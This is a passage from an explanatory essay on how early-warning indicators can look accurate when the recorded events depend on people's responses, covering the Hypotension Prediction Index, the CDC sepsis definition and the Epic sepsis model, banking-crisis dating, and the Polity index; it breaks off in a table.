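The shape of a published graph made Enevoldsen and Vistisen suspicious. The index's developers had reported an AUROC of 0.95 for predicting hypotension five minutes ahead in a separate group of patients. At one threshold on their curve of sensitivity against specificity, the index would have detected more than 60% of events with a specificity of about 100%, meaning almost no false alarms. This is hard to believe in surgery, where blood loss, the surgeon's handling of organs or the anaesthetic itself can lower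 blood pressure, as Wijeysundera and colleagues point out.

Because the algorithm is secret, Enevoldsen and Vistisen could not rerun it under another sampling rule, so they simulated current pressure and applied the developers' selection. The AUROC of pressure alone rose from 0.75 to 0.93, and the specificity of a reading below 75 rose from about 70% to 100%. The increase is larger than in the example above, partly because about 30% of their simulated non-events began below 75, compared with 16% there.

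The simulation shows that the selection could produce a curve like the published one, but it can't show how much of the index's accuracy came from the selection. Wijeysundera and colleagues cite indirect evidence from real patients. Jacquet-Lagrèze and colleagues had tested a forecast that extends the line through two recent pressure readings. When they restricted the non-events in the same way, the forecast's AUROC rose from 0.69 to 0.88.

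Most later validation studies did not settle the matter. Of the eight that Enevoldsen and Vistisen identified, three used the original selection, and three more had similarly skewed curves but did not explain exactly how they chose non-events. Only Ranucci and colleagues clearly avoided the problem, by taking a reading five to seven minutes before both events and non-events. Their AUROC of 0.768 may be more realistic, but it is based on only 77 hypotensive events, and they did not report how well current pressure predicted hypotension in the same patients.

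One study reported a positive predictive value of 12.6% for index values above 85, while the developers had reported 93.2% for values above 39. Alarms should normally be right more often at a higher threshold. The comparison is meaningless because both studies first picked events and non-events and then looked up the index, so the share of events in the data, and therefore the positive predictive value, depended on how many of each they picked. Neither figure is the chance that an alarm during an operation will be followed by hypotension.

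### The index against current blood pressure

An anaesthetist can already see the current pressure on the screen, so the index is useful as a predictor only if it predicts better than the current pressure alone (the persistence baseline). The developers had compared it with the recent change in pressure, which is a weak baseline because a drop from 100 to 90 is much less worrying than a drop from 80 to 70.

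*The Hypotension Prediction Index is equally effective in predicting intraoperative hypotension* (Mulder, Harmannij-Markusse and colleagues, 2024) reported the missing comparison between the index and blood pressure itself, in 100 surgical patients. For hypotension within five minutes, the AUROC was 0.89 for the index, 0.88 for current pressure and 0.66 for the recent change in pressure. The default index alarm agreed 97% of the time with an alarm set at 73 mmHg. Hypotension followed 31.9% of the index alarms and 32.9% of the alarms from a 72 mmHg threshold, so about two in three alarms of either kind were false.

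The review *AI for the hemodynamic assessment of critically ill and surgical patients* calls this close match the "mirror effect" and cites a study of 100 patients in which the rank correlation between the index and simultaneous pressure was 0.99. Two measures that rank readings almost identically will have almost the same AUROC.

The index's alarms are more accurate when the monitor waits to show a pop-up until the index has stayed at 85 or above for 40 seconds. Rellum, Noteboom and colleagues (2025), in *The hypotension prediction index versus mean arterial pressure in predicting intraoperative hypotension*, tested this in 91 patients with 448 hypotensive events. They counted an alarm as correct only if it stayed on until hypotension began. Hypotension followed 55.6% of the pop-ups, but only 30.6% of the instant index alarms and 27.3% of the alarms set at a mean arterial pressure of 72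 mmHg. When they added the same 40-second delay to the pressure alarms, the differences largely disappeared. The delay seems to explain the pop-up's advantage, and a hospital could add the same delay to an ordinary pressure alarm.

Rellum and colleagues also found that correct pop-ups appeared an average of 2.6 minutes before hypotension, and correct alarms at 73 mmHg an average of 2.8 minutes before. Both warning times are much shorter than the 15 minutes originally claimed, though they exclude earlier alarms that stopped and restarted, because an alarm had to stay on until the event to count.

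### The replies from the index's defenders

The strongest published comparison in favour of the index came before the critique. In *Ability of an Arterial Waveform Analysis-Derived Hypotension Prediction Index*, Davies, Vistisen and colleagues (2020) studied 255 patients and found an AUROC of 0.926 for the index against 0.807 for current pressure. Vistisen later co-wrote the critique. He and Enevoldsen noticed that only the index's curve had the suspicious skew, and the study's methods section did not give enough detail to explain why the pressure curve lacked it.

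The *European Journal of Anaesthesiology* ran a debate about the index in February 2024. Longrois and de Tymowski (2024), in *PRO*, defended it as clinically relevant and favoured a physiological approach over a "purely computational debate". Vistisen and Enevoldsen (2024), in *CON*, replied that the index needed to be revalidated or rebuilt before anyone could claim it added anything to a free pressure alarm at 70 to 75 mmHg. They also discussed an erratum that had retracted the main conclusion of a published validation study.

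The most detailed defence is *Comparison of differences in cohort (forwards) and case control (backwards) methodological approaches* (Davies, Sessler and colleagues, 2024). Five of its 14 authors worked for Edwards Lifesciences by the time it was published. The paper pooled 2,022 patients and about 4.2 million readings from nine earlier studies. Its "backward" analysis repeated the original selection. Its "forward" analysis took every usable reading outside a hypotensive episode and checked whether hypotension followed within 5, 10 or 15 minutes, with no grey zone.

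In patients with an arterial catheter, the five-minute AUROC was 0.957 with the backward method and 0.923 with the forward method. At 10 and 15 minutes, the AUROCs differed by 0.01 or less. The researchers conclude that the index predicts hypotension accurately with either method.

In the five-minute analysis, specificity fell from 95% to 84% while sensitivity stayed about the same, so the share of non-events with a false alarm roughly tripled, even though the inflation looks modest on AUROC alone. The forward analysis is also an easier test at the longer horizons, because an event that begins two minutes after the reading counts as a success in the 5-, 10- and 15-minute windows alike. The backward analysis uses a reading from a fixed time before the event. The similar forward results at all three horizons are therefore weak evidence of how well the index works 15 minutes ahead.

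The same study undermines the claim that the index predicts better than pressure. Current pressure had a forward AUROC of 0.932 at five minutes, slightly above the index's 0.923, and its AUROC was also slightly higher at 10 and 15 minutes. This result is hard to reconcile with the 0.807 from 2020. It comes from 1,210 patients with an arterial catheter, nearly five times as many as in the earlier study.

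Davies, Sessler and colleagues attribute the strong result for pressure to "mathematical coupling", because the event is a later value of the same variable. Heart rate and the volume of blood per heartbeat also predicted their own later values well in these data. A high AUROC for pressure is therefore unremarkable, as they argue, but by the same reasoning so is the index's high AUROC, because the index comes from the same pressure wave and benefits from the same persistence.

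The researchers also deny that the index simply mirrors pressure. None of its 23 features is pressure itself, and at a pressure of exactly 75 the index ranged from 7 to 98. Pressure explained 77% of the index's variation. A model could reproduce pressure from other features of the wave, but the wide range at 75 suggests that those features sometimes matter. Even so, they did not raise the index's AUROC above that of pressure. The researchers reported a 7.6% net improvement in classifying readings when they weighted missed events and false alarms equally, though such a figure depends on the alarm thresholds chosen for the comparison.

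Their last objection is that a pressure alarm would cause too much treatment. Only 18% of readings of 72 mmHg were followed by hypotension within 15 minutes, so treating every one would be unnecessary 82% of the time. This is a good reason to look at the patient before treating a number, but it doesn't favor the index, whose instant alarm was wrong about as often as the pressure alarm in both studies that compared them. The 18% figure also shows a problem with the original data selection. Most patients with a pressure of 72 did not go on to have hypotension, but every patient with that reading in the developers' data did.

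### Why acting on the alarm can still reduce hypotension

Some randomized trials found that patients had less hypotension when clinicians followed the index. In one trial that Mukkamala and colleagues review, patients spent a median of 8.0 minutes with low blood pressure, compared with 32.7 minutes under standard care. *The Use of the Hypotension Prediction Index Integrated in an Algorithm* (Tsoumpa et al., 2021) reports a similar benefit in 99 patients. The median shortfall below 65 mmHg, averaged over the whole operation, was 0.16 mmHg with the index and 0.50 mmHg without it.

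The index could produce these results even if it predicted nothing beyond what current pressure predicts. An alarm that goes off at about 73 mmHg leaves 8 mmHg before the pressure reaches 65. If the clinician then gives fluid or a drug that narrows the blood vessels, the pressure rises and some patients who would have fallen below 65 no longer do. The faulty selection exaggerated how often an alarm is right but did not change what the treatment does to a patient.

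The timing of an alarm probably matters more than the algorithm. Wijeysundera and colleagues describe a trial of 1,598 patients in which extra alarms for a systolic pressure below 80 mmHg did not reduce hypotension, perhaps because they went off only after it had begun. Clinicians also have to respond to the alarms. In a trial of 214 patients, the index made no difference to the amount of hypotension, and Mukkamala and colleagues note that staff acted on only about half of its alarms.

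Early treatment has a drawback when most alarms are false. In the 2021 trial, patients in the index group spent more time with high blood pressure and received more phenylephrine, a drug that raises it. Enevoldsen and Vistisen add that the trials may have made clinicians more attentive to blood pressure generally, an effect that a plain alarm at 75 might also have.

*Impact of hypotension prediction index-guided management on intraoperative hypotension and postoperative outcomes* (Ripollés-Melchor, Zorrilla-Vaca and colleagues, 2025) combined eight randomized trials covering 1,534 abdominal surgery patients. In the seven trials that reported time with a pressure below 65, covering 617 patients, the index groups spent about 20 minutes less below that level. The researchers rated the evidence on hypotension as at high risk of bias because clinicians knew which patients had the index.

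Kidney injury is a better test of whether the alarm prevents harm, because doctors diagnose it from blood creatinine and urine output, not blood pressure. In the four trials that measured it (1,310 patients), the odds of kidney injury were 15% lower with the index, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 36% lower to 13% higher. The pooled results for complications, deaths and length of stay also showed no clear benefit.

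Most of those patients came from a single multicentre trial of 917 people having abdominal surgery, which Ripollés-Melchor and colleagues published in 2025. According to *Beyond the numbers* (Passos, Melo and colleagues, 2026), care guided by the index did not reduce moderate or severe kidney injury within seven days, although patients in that group received more drugs to raise their blood pressure. The published report lacked detailed figures on how much hypotension each group had, so it's unclear whether guided care did little to reduce hypotension or reduced it without protecting the kidneys.

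Passos and colleagues lean toward the second explanation. Hypotension during surgery may partly reflect a frail patient or a difficult operation, in which case raising the pressure would not remove the underlying danger. The drugs used to raise it may also affect blood flow within the kidney. If they are right, even a perfectly validated hypotension alarm could have little effect on kidney injury, because recorded hypotension is a poor proxy for that injury.

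None of these trials isolates the value of the algorithm, because none compared it with an equally early pressure alarm. In early 2026, Mulder, Florax and colleagues published the protocol for a trial that will make this comparison, *Comparison of a mean arterial pressure alarm to the hypotension prediction index*. They plan to randomize 142 patients in the Netherlands to an alarm at an index above 85 or at a pressure below 72 mmHg, with part of the monitor covered so that clinicians can't tell which alarm they are hearing. They aim to show that the pressure alarm is no worse on the main outcome, the depth and duration of hypotension. They will also record kidney injury, heart injury and deaths, but 142 patients are probably too few to detect a difference in these.

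## When the response to danger defines the event

The hypotension alarm's developers selected their cases afterwards, from complete recordings. Often the people who responded to the danger have already selected the cases, as the neurosurgeons in the brain-shunt research did by deciding when to operate. Hospitals count sepsis cases and economists date banking crises in much the same way, on a far larger scale.

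People who suspect danger may act on the suspicion. A doctor orders antibiotics, a finance ministry guarantees bank deposits, or an AI developer decides to add safeguards as a precaution. These actions leave dated records, but the danger often doesn't, so researchers who later need a list of events build it from records of actions. Sometimes the indicator also uses these records. Either way, the indicator can score well by predicting what people did, even if it carries no information about the danger they feared.

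Some simple algebra separates the danger from the response. Let *p* be the probability of the harm, *r* the probability that people respond when the harm is present, and *f* the probability that they respond when it is absent. If the response defines the event, then

P(recorded event) = *p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

An indicator associated with a higher *r* or *f* will also be associated with more recorded events, even if *p* is the same everywhere. Suppose 5% of patients on every hospital ward have a dangerous infection, and no uninfected patients are treated for it. Doctors on well-staffed wards recognize 80% of the infections, and doctors on other wards recognize 40%. The recorded rate will be 4% on the well-staffed wards and 2% on the others, so good staffing will look like a warning sign of doubled risk.

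### Doctors' orders in the definition of sepsis

Sepsis is life-threatening organ dysfunction that occurs when the body's response to an infection goes wrong. The CDC's *Hospital Toolkit for Adult Sepsis Surveillance* reports more than 1.7 million adult cases and 270,000 deaths a year in the United States. No test can confirm sepsis, so doctors judge from signs of infection and failing organs.

The CDC counts sepsis cases using a definition called the Adult Sepsis Event, which a computer can apply to hospital records. *Sepsis in silico* describes its two parts, presumed infection and organ dysfunction. Presumed infection requires an order for a blood culture (a test for microbes in the blood) and four qualifying days of antimicrobial drugs such as antibiotics. Organ dysfunction requires at least one item from a list, which includes starting the patient on vasopressors, drugs that raise blood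 pressure. The respiratory item also depends on treatment, according to *The future of healthcare‐associated infection surveillance*.

So a patient normally becomes a case only if a doctor ordered a culture and kept the patient on antimicrobials. *Trends in the incidence and outcome of sepsis* applied a similar definition to 50.5 million hospital inpatients in Japan between 2010 and 2017. Only 4.6 million had a blood culture, so the other 91% could not count as sepsis cases however ill they were. Of those with a culture, 3.4 million received the required antibiotics, and 2.0 million of these also had organ dysfunction. Most of the 91% presumably had no infection worth testing for, but the number who did can't be determined from the records.

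The recorded date of sepsis also depends on what doctors did. The CDC's reporting instructions (2017) use the day staff collected the diagnostic test or the first qualifying day of antimicrobials, whichever is earlier. If staff drew the culture on day 5 but started the drugs on day 4, the sepsis is dated to day 4. Under this rule, an alarm that goes off a day before sepsis has gone off a day before somebody acted, and the infection may have started much earlier.

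Researchers who build prediction models often use Sepsis-3, the international clinical definition, but they too have to define "infection" using data recorded in a database. *FedSepsis*, for example, counts a suspected infection when a patient receives at least two doses of antimicrobials and staff order a culture. If the drugs come first, the culture must follow within 24 hours. If the culture comes first, the drugs must follow within 72 hours.

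The CDC had good reasons for its definition. National estimates before 2017 relied mainly on billing codes, which showed sepsis becoming more common and less deadly. But hospitals earn more for a sepsis code, and coding for the most common underlying infections was flat or falling over the same period. Under the new definition, sepsis incidence and outcomes were stable from 2009 to 2014. The agency meant the definition for counting past cases, where consistency matters more than speed, and not for managing individual patients. The definition becomes a problem when someone uses it to judge an early warning.

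### A perfect alarm and one that copies the doctor

According to *The future of healthcare‐associated infection surveillance*, the CDC definition identifies sepsis with a sensitivity of 70%, a specificity of 98% and a positive predictive value of 70%. A hypothetical hospital with the same figures illustrates how these errors can affect an alarm.

Suppose that 100 of 1,600 patients have sepsis. The records also list 100 cases, but only 70 are real, and the other 30 are patients with some other illness. The records miss 30 real cases because no doctor gave those patients antibiotics. Doctors did give antibiotics to 150 of the 1,500 patients without sepsis, including the 30 listed by mistake. One alarm goes off whenever a doctor orders antibiotics. A second alarm goes off for all 100 patients with sepsis and nobody else.

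| Alarm | Judged against | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies antibiotic orders | True sepsis | 70% | 90% | 32% | 0.80 |
| Copies antibiotic orders | Recorded sepsis | 100% | 92% | 45% | 0.96 |
| Perfect | True sepsis | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Perfect | Recorded sepsis | 70% | 98% | 70% | 0.84 |

Measured against the records, the alarm that gives doctors no new information scores higher than the perfect one. The 30 patients flagged only by the perfect alarm count as false alarms, even though they have not been treated and would benefit most from a warning.

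### What the Epic sepsis model uses

Epic Systems, which sells medical-record software, developed one of the most widely used sepsis alarms in US hospitals. The Epic sepsis model is a logistic regression that calculates a score from 0 to 100 every 20 minutes from the data in a patient's record. At the University of Michigan's hospital, a score of 6 or more triggers an alert, which is within Epic's recommended threshold range of 5 to 8.

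*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) lists antibiotics among the model's inputs. Antibiotics are also part of the CDC definition of sepsis, so a single order can both raise the score and help the case meet the definition. It is less clear whether orders for blood cultures or other tests also affect the score, because the model is proprietary. In a statement reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Epic denied that the model's workings were secret and said that administrators can see the full formula and inputs on their own systems.

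Karandeep Singh, one of Kamran's co-authors, told TechTarget after an earlier study that Epic had developed the model with sepsis defined by billing codes alone, which he called imprecise. Billing codes also depend on a human response, since a patient gets one for sepsis only if somebody at the hospital decides that the illness was sepsis.

### Testing the model before doctors act

Kamran and colleagues studied adult inpatients at the University of Michigan between October 2018 and December 2020, excluding those who arrived with sepsis. Of the remaining 77,582 hospitalizations, 3,766 (4.9%) met either the CDC definition of sepsis or one that Medicare uses to judge the quality of care. The Medicare definition, as they applied it, requires signs of inflammation and organ dysfunction within six hours of each other.

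They then looked for the first order that suggested a doctor was worried: antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture, or a measurement of lactate, which builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria. A lactate measurement was the first order in 47.1% of cases.

For each patient, the researchers took the highest score the model had produced by each of three points in time.

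| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only scores before the sepsis criteria were met | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only scores before both the criteria and the first order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The first row includes scores from patients who already had sepsis, so it isn't a forecast. The second row is the usual test, and the model still does better than chance. In the third row, the model does no better than chance. Its alerts are right about as often as picking at random from all patients, 4.9% of whom developed sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) compares this accuracy to a coin toss.

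The sensitivities imply that the model flagged roughly 2,980 of the 3,766 cases at some time during the stay. It flagged about 1,540 of these only after the patient met the criteria, about 680 after the first order but before the criteria, and about 750 before any order. In about three-quarters of the flagged cases, the flag came after a doctor had ordered something or the patient had met the definition of sepsis.

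The result also depended on which order the researchers used as the cut-off. The AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.61 when they stopped at the first order for fluids, but to 0.53 when they stopped at the first blood culture, which doctors often order when they strongly suspect sepsis. Stopping at either kind of test gave 0.49, and stopping at either kind of treatment gave 0.55. Kamran and colleagues take this difference as a sign that the model was drawing on doctors' suspicions. They also note that the tests tended to come earlier than the treatments, which made prediction harder for a reason unrelated to suspicion.

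### Whether the model simply had less data

An early score uses less information than a late one, so the accuracy would have fallen somewhat even if the model had not used doctors' orders. The typical septic patient's record held 22 laboratory and medication orders at the time of the first order, compared with 79 when the patient met the criteria.

Kamran and colleagues checked this in two ways. They divided the patients into five groups by the number of orders on record at the start of treatment. In every group, the model did worse at predictions made before treatment than at predictions made before the criteria were met, though the gap narrowed as the number of orders grew. They also built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, a drop of 0.09, while the Epic model's fell by 0.15.

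If the comparison model's drop reflects the performance lost by predicting earlier, then earlier prediction explains about 60% of the Epic model's drop, and its use of doctors' orders explains the other 40% or so. This split is rough. The comparison model relied partly on facts that don't change during a stay, such as age, so it may have lost less from an early cut-off than the Epic model would have lost anyway. On the other hand, nursing scores may themselves reflect worry about a patient. The researchers conclude that both explanations probably contribute.

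Taking each patient's highest score may have lowered the results further. Patients who never develop sepsis never meet the criteria, so their highest score in the usual test presumably comes from the whole stay, which had a median length of 86 hours. Half of the septic patients met the criteria within 5 hours, which left fewer scores to choose from, and the highest of a few scores tends to be lower than the highest of many. If every score were an independent random number, a patient with *m* scores would have a higher maximum than a patient with *n* scores with probability *m*/(*m* + *n*). For 5 hours against 86, with three scores an hour, that is 15/273, or about 5%. One patient's successive scores are far from independent, so the real effect must be much smaller. But some effect of this kind would explain why the AUROC fell slightly below 0.5, the value expected for a score with no predictive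 power.

The cut-off at the first order may also have been too strict. A doctor can order a lactate measurement without specifically suspecting sepsis, and 38% of the lactate orders came as part of a standard set. An alert that arrives after such an order could still give the doctor new information. The figure of 0.47 is therefore weak evidence that the model contains no early information, though the study is much stronger evidence that the usual test credited the model with cases doctors were already pursuing.

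### Epic's reply and the revised model

Epic responded to the study by saying that multiple organizations had studied the model, according to *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. It had answered the earlier Michigan study in more detail, and one of its objections was that the alert threshold of 6 was low and suited a team that wanted to catch more possible cases. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms, but it can't change the AUROC.

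Epic also told TechTarget that doctors recognize many septic patients on their own, and that the model is meant to find the harder cases they might miss. Hospitals do need help with those cases, but the Michigan test can only partly measure whether the model provides it. The CDC definition does not count a septic patient whom no doctor ever treated as a case, so finding one does not improve the model's score. The Medicare definition includes some untreated patients, but only 228 of the 3,766 recorded cases (6.1%) had none of the four orders. The earlier study came closer to testing Epic's claim. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that only 7% of the sepsis cases in that study were patients whom the model flagged and who had not received timely antibiotics.

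In its defence, Epic cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health, a hospital group in South Carolina, that linked the system to 4% lower mortality among sepsis patients. Although death is an objective outcome, who counts as a sepsis patient depends on whether doctors suspect sepsis. Suppose 200 of 1,000 sepsis patients die, a rate of 20%. If an alarm leads doctors to diagnose 100 more patients with milder cases, 5 of whom die, the rate falls to 18.6% even though the alarm saved no one. Measuring mortality among all patients, or among all those with a high score, would avoid this problem.

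Kamran and colleagues cite another study, by Burgin and colleagues, that did not depend in the same way on who counts as a case. It looked at how quickly septic patients received antibiotics and found no improvement when hospitals used the model.

The Michigan scores come from the original model. Epic has since released a new version, which STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* describes from company documents. The new version relies less on antibiotic orders and uses a more commonly accepted definition of when sepsis begins, and Epic recommends training it on each hospital's own data before use. Becker's Hospital Review's *Accuracy of Epic’s sepsis model faces scrutiny* quotes the company's 2022 claim that hospitals using the new version had seen more timely alerts and fewer false positives. The company gave no figures, and the number of false positives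 depends on which patients the hospitals counted as having sepsis.

Removing antibiotic orders from the inputs prevents the model from using the doctor's decision directly. The event can still depend on that decision, because the CDC definition and the usual coding of Sepsis-3 both require antimicrobials and a culture. A model trained on one hospital's records may then learn from age, ward or vital signs which patients that hospital's doctors tend to treat. The same cut-off at the first order would show whether the new version gives more warning than the old one.

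### Dating a banking crisis by the rescue

Economists also lack a direct test for a failing banking system. Banks can hide bad loans for years, and reliable figures on losses are scarce in poorer countries. But governments announce when they close banks or take them over. *Systemic Banking Crises Revisited* (Laeven and Valencia, 2018) uses such measures to date crises in a widely used database, which lists 151 systemic crises between 1970 and 2017.

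A crisis normally has to meet two conditions. The banking system must show significant distress, such as runs, losses or closures, and the government must respond to significant losses with significant intervention. Laeven and Valencia count the intervention as significant if the government used at least three of these six measures:

- freezing deposits or closing the banks temporarily
- nationalizing important banks
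- spending at least 3% of GDP on restructuring banks
- lending banks at least 5% of their deposits and foreign liabilities
- guaranteeing bank liabilities on a large scale
- buying assets worth at least 5% of GDP from financial institutions

The crisis begins in the first year that meets both conditions, although the first condition is enough if losses are severe. Losses are severe if more than 20% of loans have gone bad, if banks holding at least 20% of the system's assets have closed, or if restructuring, which is also a response, has cost the government more than 5% of GDP.

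A government that delays its rescue can therefore delay the recorded crisis. Laeven and Valencia place Japan's crisis in the late 1990s. *Banking Crises without Panics* (Baron, Verner and Xiong, 2020) describes most major Japanese banks as close to insolvency in the early 1990s, after property and share prices crashed. Regulators tolerated the losses and creditors expected state protection, so no panic broke out until the autumn of 1997. A warning in 1990 would count as a false alarm in any test that allows two or three years between a warning and a crisis.

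The probability of a response, *r* in the formula above, also varies between countries. Laeven and Valencia find that rich countries are more likely to guarantee bank liabilities, arguably because better institutions or healthier public finances make the promise believable. A guarantee counts as one of the three measures, so the same losses may be slightly more likely to be recorded as a crisis in a country that can afford to promise a rescue. The overlap is more direct for an indicator based on central bank lending to commercial banks, because that lending is one of the listed measures.

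### Separating the shock from the response

Boyd, De Nicolò and Loukoianova (2010), in *Banking Crises and Crisis Dating*, tried to measure bank shocks separately from the government's response to them. They started from a simple model in which banks compete for insured deposits and make risky loans. A systemic bank shock occurs when the banking system as a whole makes a loss. The government steps in once it can see that the banks are insolvent, which may be later. A shock, whatever its cause, reduces lending, deposits and profits and raises the interest rate on loans. Severe movements in these quantities can therefore indicate a shock without relying on a government decision.

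The researchers compared such measures with four well-known lists of crises, including an earlier edition of Laeven and Valencia's. The lists often disagreed about when a crisis had started or ended. The shock measures consistently predicted the crisis dates on all four, which Boyd and colleagues interpret as evidence that the lists record delayed government responses. This result alone could also mean that falling lending and profits help to cause crises, and that the lists date those crises correctly. But the researchers also reviewed the compilers' methods and found that nearly all had taken their information from government sources and defined crises by government actions.

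The distinction matters in research on deposit insurance. Many economists argue that deposit insurance makes banks riskier, because depositors who will get their money back anyway have little reason to avoid a reckless bank. Earlier studies using the crisis lists supported this view, but Boyd and colleagues found that deposit insurance had no effect on the probability of a bank shock.

The formula shows how both results could be true. Suppose, for illustration, that the probability of a shock is 5% a year with or without deposit insurance, and that governments intervene after 80% of shocks in a country with insurance and 50% in a country without it. The first country will have a recorded crisis in 4% of years and the second in 2.5%. A researcher using the crisis list would conclude that insurance raises the risk of a crisis by 60%, when it raises only the chance of intervention. Failing to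 find an effect on shocks doesn't prove that there is none, but a regulator who relied only on the first result might abolish a protection that was not causing the shocks.

Other findings also changed. A banking system with a few dominant banks was more likely to suffer a shock, contrary to what other researchers had reported. Currency crises raised the probability of both a shock and a government response, so that link doesn't depend on which of the two defines the event.

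Under the shock measures, an ordinary recession may look like bank trouble, because the model counts a fall in companies' demand for loans as a shock, just like a wave of defaults. Defining the event by a drop in lending would also create a new overlap between the event and rapid credit growth, the most popular warning sign of banking crises. Lending that has risen unusually fast has further to fall back to trend, as with the overvalued currencies discussed earlier.

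### Dating crises by bank shares

Baron and colleagues used bank share prices instead. Shareholders lose money before depositors and other creditors do, so a large fall in bank shares should come early in a crisis, whether or not the government reacts. The researchers collected prices and dividends, many by hand from old newspapers, for 46 countries from 1870 to 2016, and looked for falls of at least 30%.

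An earlier draft, *Identifying Banking Crises* (2018), explains that using share prices alone produced a number of false positives, because bank shares can crash with the rest of the market while the banks remain sound. The final list therefore contains two kinds of crisis. In the first, bank shares fall 30% and there is historical evidence of widespread bank failures, meaning the failure of one of the five largest banks or at least six more failures than normal. The second is a panic, in which creditors suddenly withdraw money from a large part of the banking system.

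Compared with the combined lists of earlier researchers, the 2020 version adds 27 crises and removes 53. Some of the additions are recent, such as the euro-area crises of 2011. Others had dropped out of the standard lists, including a series of bank runs in Japan in 1922, when bank shares fell by 40.5%. The removals include Germany in 1977, where an existing list recorded only that certain savings institutions had "faced problems". Bank shares there had fallen by 11.7%, and the researchers found no sign of unusual trouble in newspapers from the time. Some mistakes had spread because each new list borrowed from the last. One list dates a crisis in Italy to 1935 because two earlier studies did, although the crisis began in 1930 and was largely over by 1935.

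Share prices can also be used to estimate how late the older dates are. On average, bank shares had fallen by 30% about 2.9 months before the earliest date on the existing lists. The researchers call this estimate conservative because they assumed that each crisis began in January, since most lists give only a year. An average lag of a few months is small for annual data, but the lag can be longer in individual cases, such as Japan's.

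The new list still includes some government responses. Baron and colleagues count forced mergers, nationalizations and injections of public money as bank failures, because rescued banks would otherwise be missing from the record. Share prices may also reflect the expected response, since investors who count on a rescue have less reason to sell.

### A new circularity for share prices

The list creates a new problem for using bank shares as a warning. Suppose the alarm is a 20% fall in the bank share index from its last peak. The index can't fall by 30% without first falling by 20%, so the alarm will precede or coincide with every crisis that is on the list because of a share-price crash, and its sensitivity for those crises will be 100%.

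The alarm would also seem to be right fairly often. Suppose an index of bank shares moves in small steps like a fair bet, so that past prices don't help predict the next change. Once the index has fallen from 100 to 80, the chance that it reaches 70 before it returns to 100 is (100 − 80)/(100 − 70), or two-thirds. That proportion of alarms would be followed by a "crash" even though the price changes were unpredictable. Requiring bank failures as well would lower the proportion but leave the sensitivity at 100%.

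The problem also affects other measures that contain bank share prices, such as the market value of banks relative to their debts. Credit growth is not part of the definition, so a researcher can test it against the share-price list with less worry about circularity than against a list based on falling loans.

Baron and colleagues' results mostly avoid this problem. They date panics from historical accounts, not share prices, and find that bank shares had already fallen by 30% before the panic in 69 of 93 cases. The panic came on average 7.5 months after the fall. They describe this as an in-sample analysis, because the crises on their list had partly qualified through share prices, but the result held when they repeated the analysis with the older lists. Their most independent test uses no list of crises. Three years after bank shares fell by at least 30%, real GDP was 3.4% lower than otherwise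 expected, after allowing for falls in other shares. GDP isn't calculated from share prices, so the definition of a crisis can't have produced this result.

### Why economists still date crises by the response

Laeven and Valencia dated banking crises by government measures to make the dating less subjective. With six measures and published thresholds, two researchers should usually arrive at the same date. Earlier researchers often decided from written histories whether a country's troubles amounted to a crisis. Such judgements are hard to repeat, and Baron and colleagues point out that historians tend to remember the episodes that ended worst. An indicator that predicts deep recessions will then seem to predict banking crises, because a deep recession is part of why people called the episode a crisis.

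Intervention is also a sensible sign of danger. Governments rarely spend 3% of GDP on healthy banks, and Laeven and Valencia set their thresholds high so that a few precautionary steps would not count as a systemic crisis. Successful support can also keep losses low, so a list based only on losses would miss some of the crises that governments handled best. Using intervention to identify crises also works in countries where there is no stock market or banks' accounts are unreliable, while the share-price data cover only 46 countries.

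Laeven and Valencia's crisis dates agree reasonably well with other evidence. Many of their episodes also appear under a simple alternative definition based on credit and GDP growth, particularly in rich countries. Chaudron and de Haan used the number and size of bank failures to date four crises that different databases date very differently, and Laeven and Valencia report that the resulting dates closely match their own.

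This is a good defence of the list as a history of crises that governments had to deal with, but a weaker defence of it as a test for early warnings, because researchers can agree on the date of a rescue without knowing when the danger began. The error is probably small for an indicator unrelated to governments' readiness to act, such as a fall in exports. For deposit insurance, public debt or central bank lending, the list may mostly measure which governments step in and how soon.

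## When the outcome is written into the indicator

Civil wars are easier to date than banking crises. Researchers usually record one when fighting between a government and its opponents has killed at least 1,000 people, so a slow official response doesn't delay the date. But even when events are recorded independently of an indicator, the indicator can be circular if the people who assign its values know about the fighting. Doctors who read an electrocardiogram after seeing a high troponin have the same problem. It also affected the Polity index, which researchers have long used to study which kinds of government are prone to civil war.

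### How the Polity score works

Polity gives each country's government a yearly score from −10 (full autocracy) to +10 (full democracy), going back to 1800. Coders use historical sources and news reports to assign points toward the score for three things: how the ruler takes office (−3 to +3), how far other institutions limit the ruler's power (−3 to +4), and how political groups compete (−4 to +3).

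For political competition, a country gets the most points if stable parties compete peacefully and the fewest if the regime allows no opposition. The "factional" category falls between these and covers countries where rival blocs pursue narrow interests and refuse to compromise. It is worth +1 point, or 0 if the bloc in power also restricts its rivals. Vreeland (2008), in *The Effect of Political Regime on Civil War*, quotes a 1989 description in which this competition is frequently violent and, in extreme cases, may appear "in the establishment of rival governments and in civil war". Polity's later short definition omits violence, but under the detailed checklist, coders should still use the category when a country holds democratic elections amid persistent, widespread rebellion or ethnic conflict.

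### Why the middle of the scale looked dangerous

*Toward a Democratic Civil Peace* (Hegre, Gates and colleagues, 2001) studied 152 countries between 1816 and 1992. It found that democracies and harsh autocracies had few civil wars, while the regimes in between had the most, even when they had had time to settle after a political change. Political scientists call this pattern the inverted U, and it became a standard warning about half-finished democratization. A 2017 Brookings policy brief, *Democracy and civil war*, still presented it as strong evidence.

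The factional category could produce some of this pattern by arithmetic. Suppose one country has an elected president whose legislature often blocks proposals, and another has an unconstrained dictator chosen by a ruling party. Suppose coders then decide that political competition in both countries has become factional, with the bloc in power restricting its rivals.

| | Points for office and limits on power | Score with usual competition | Score with factional competition |
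|---|---|---|---|
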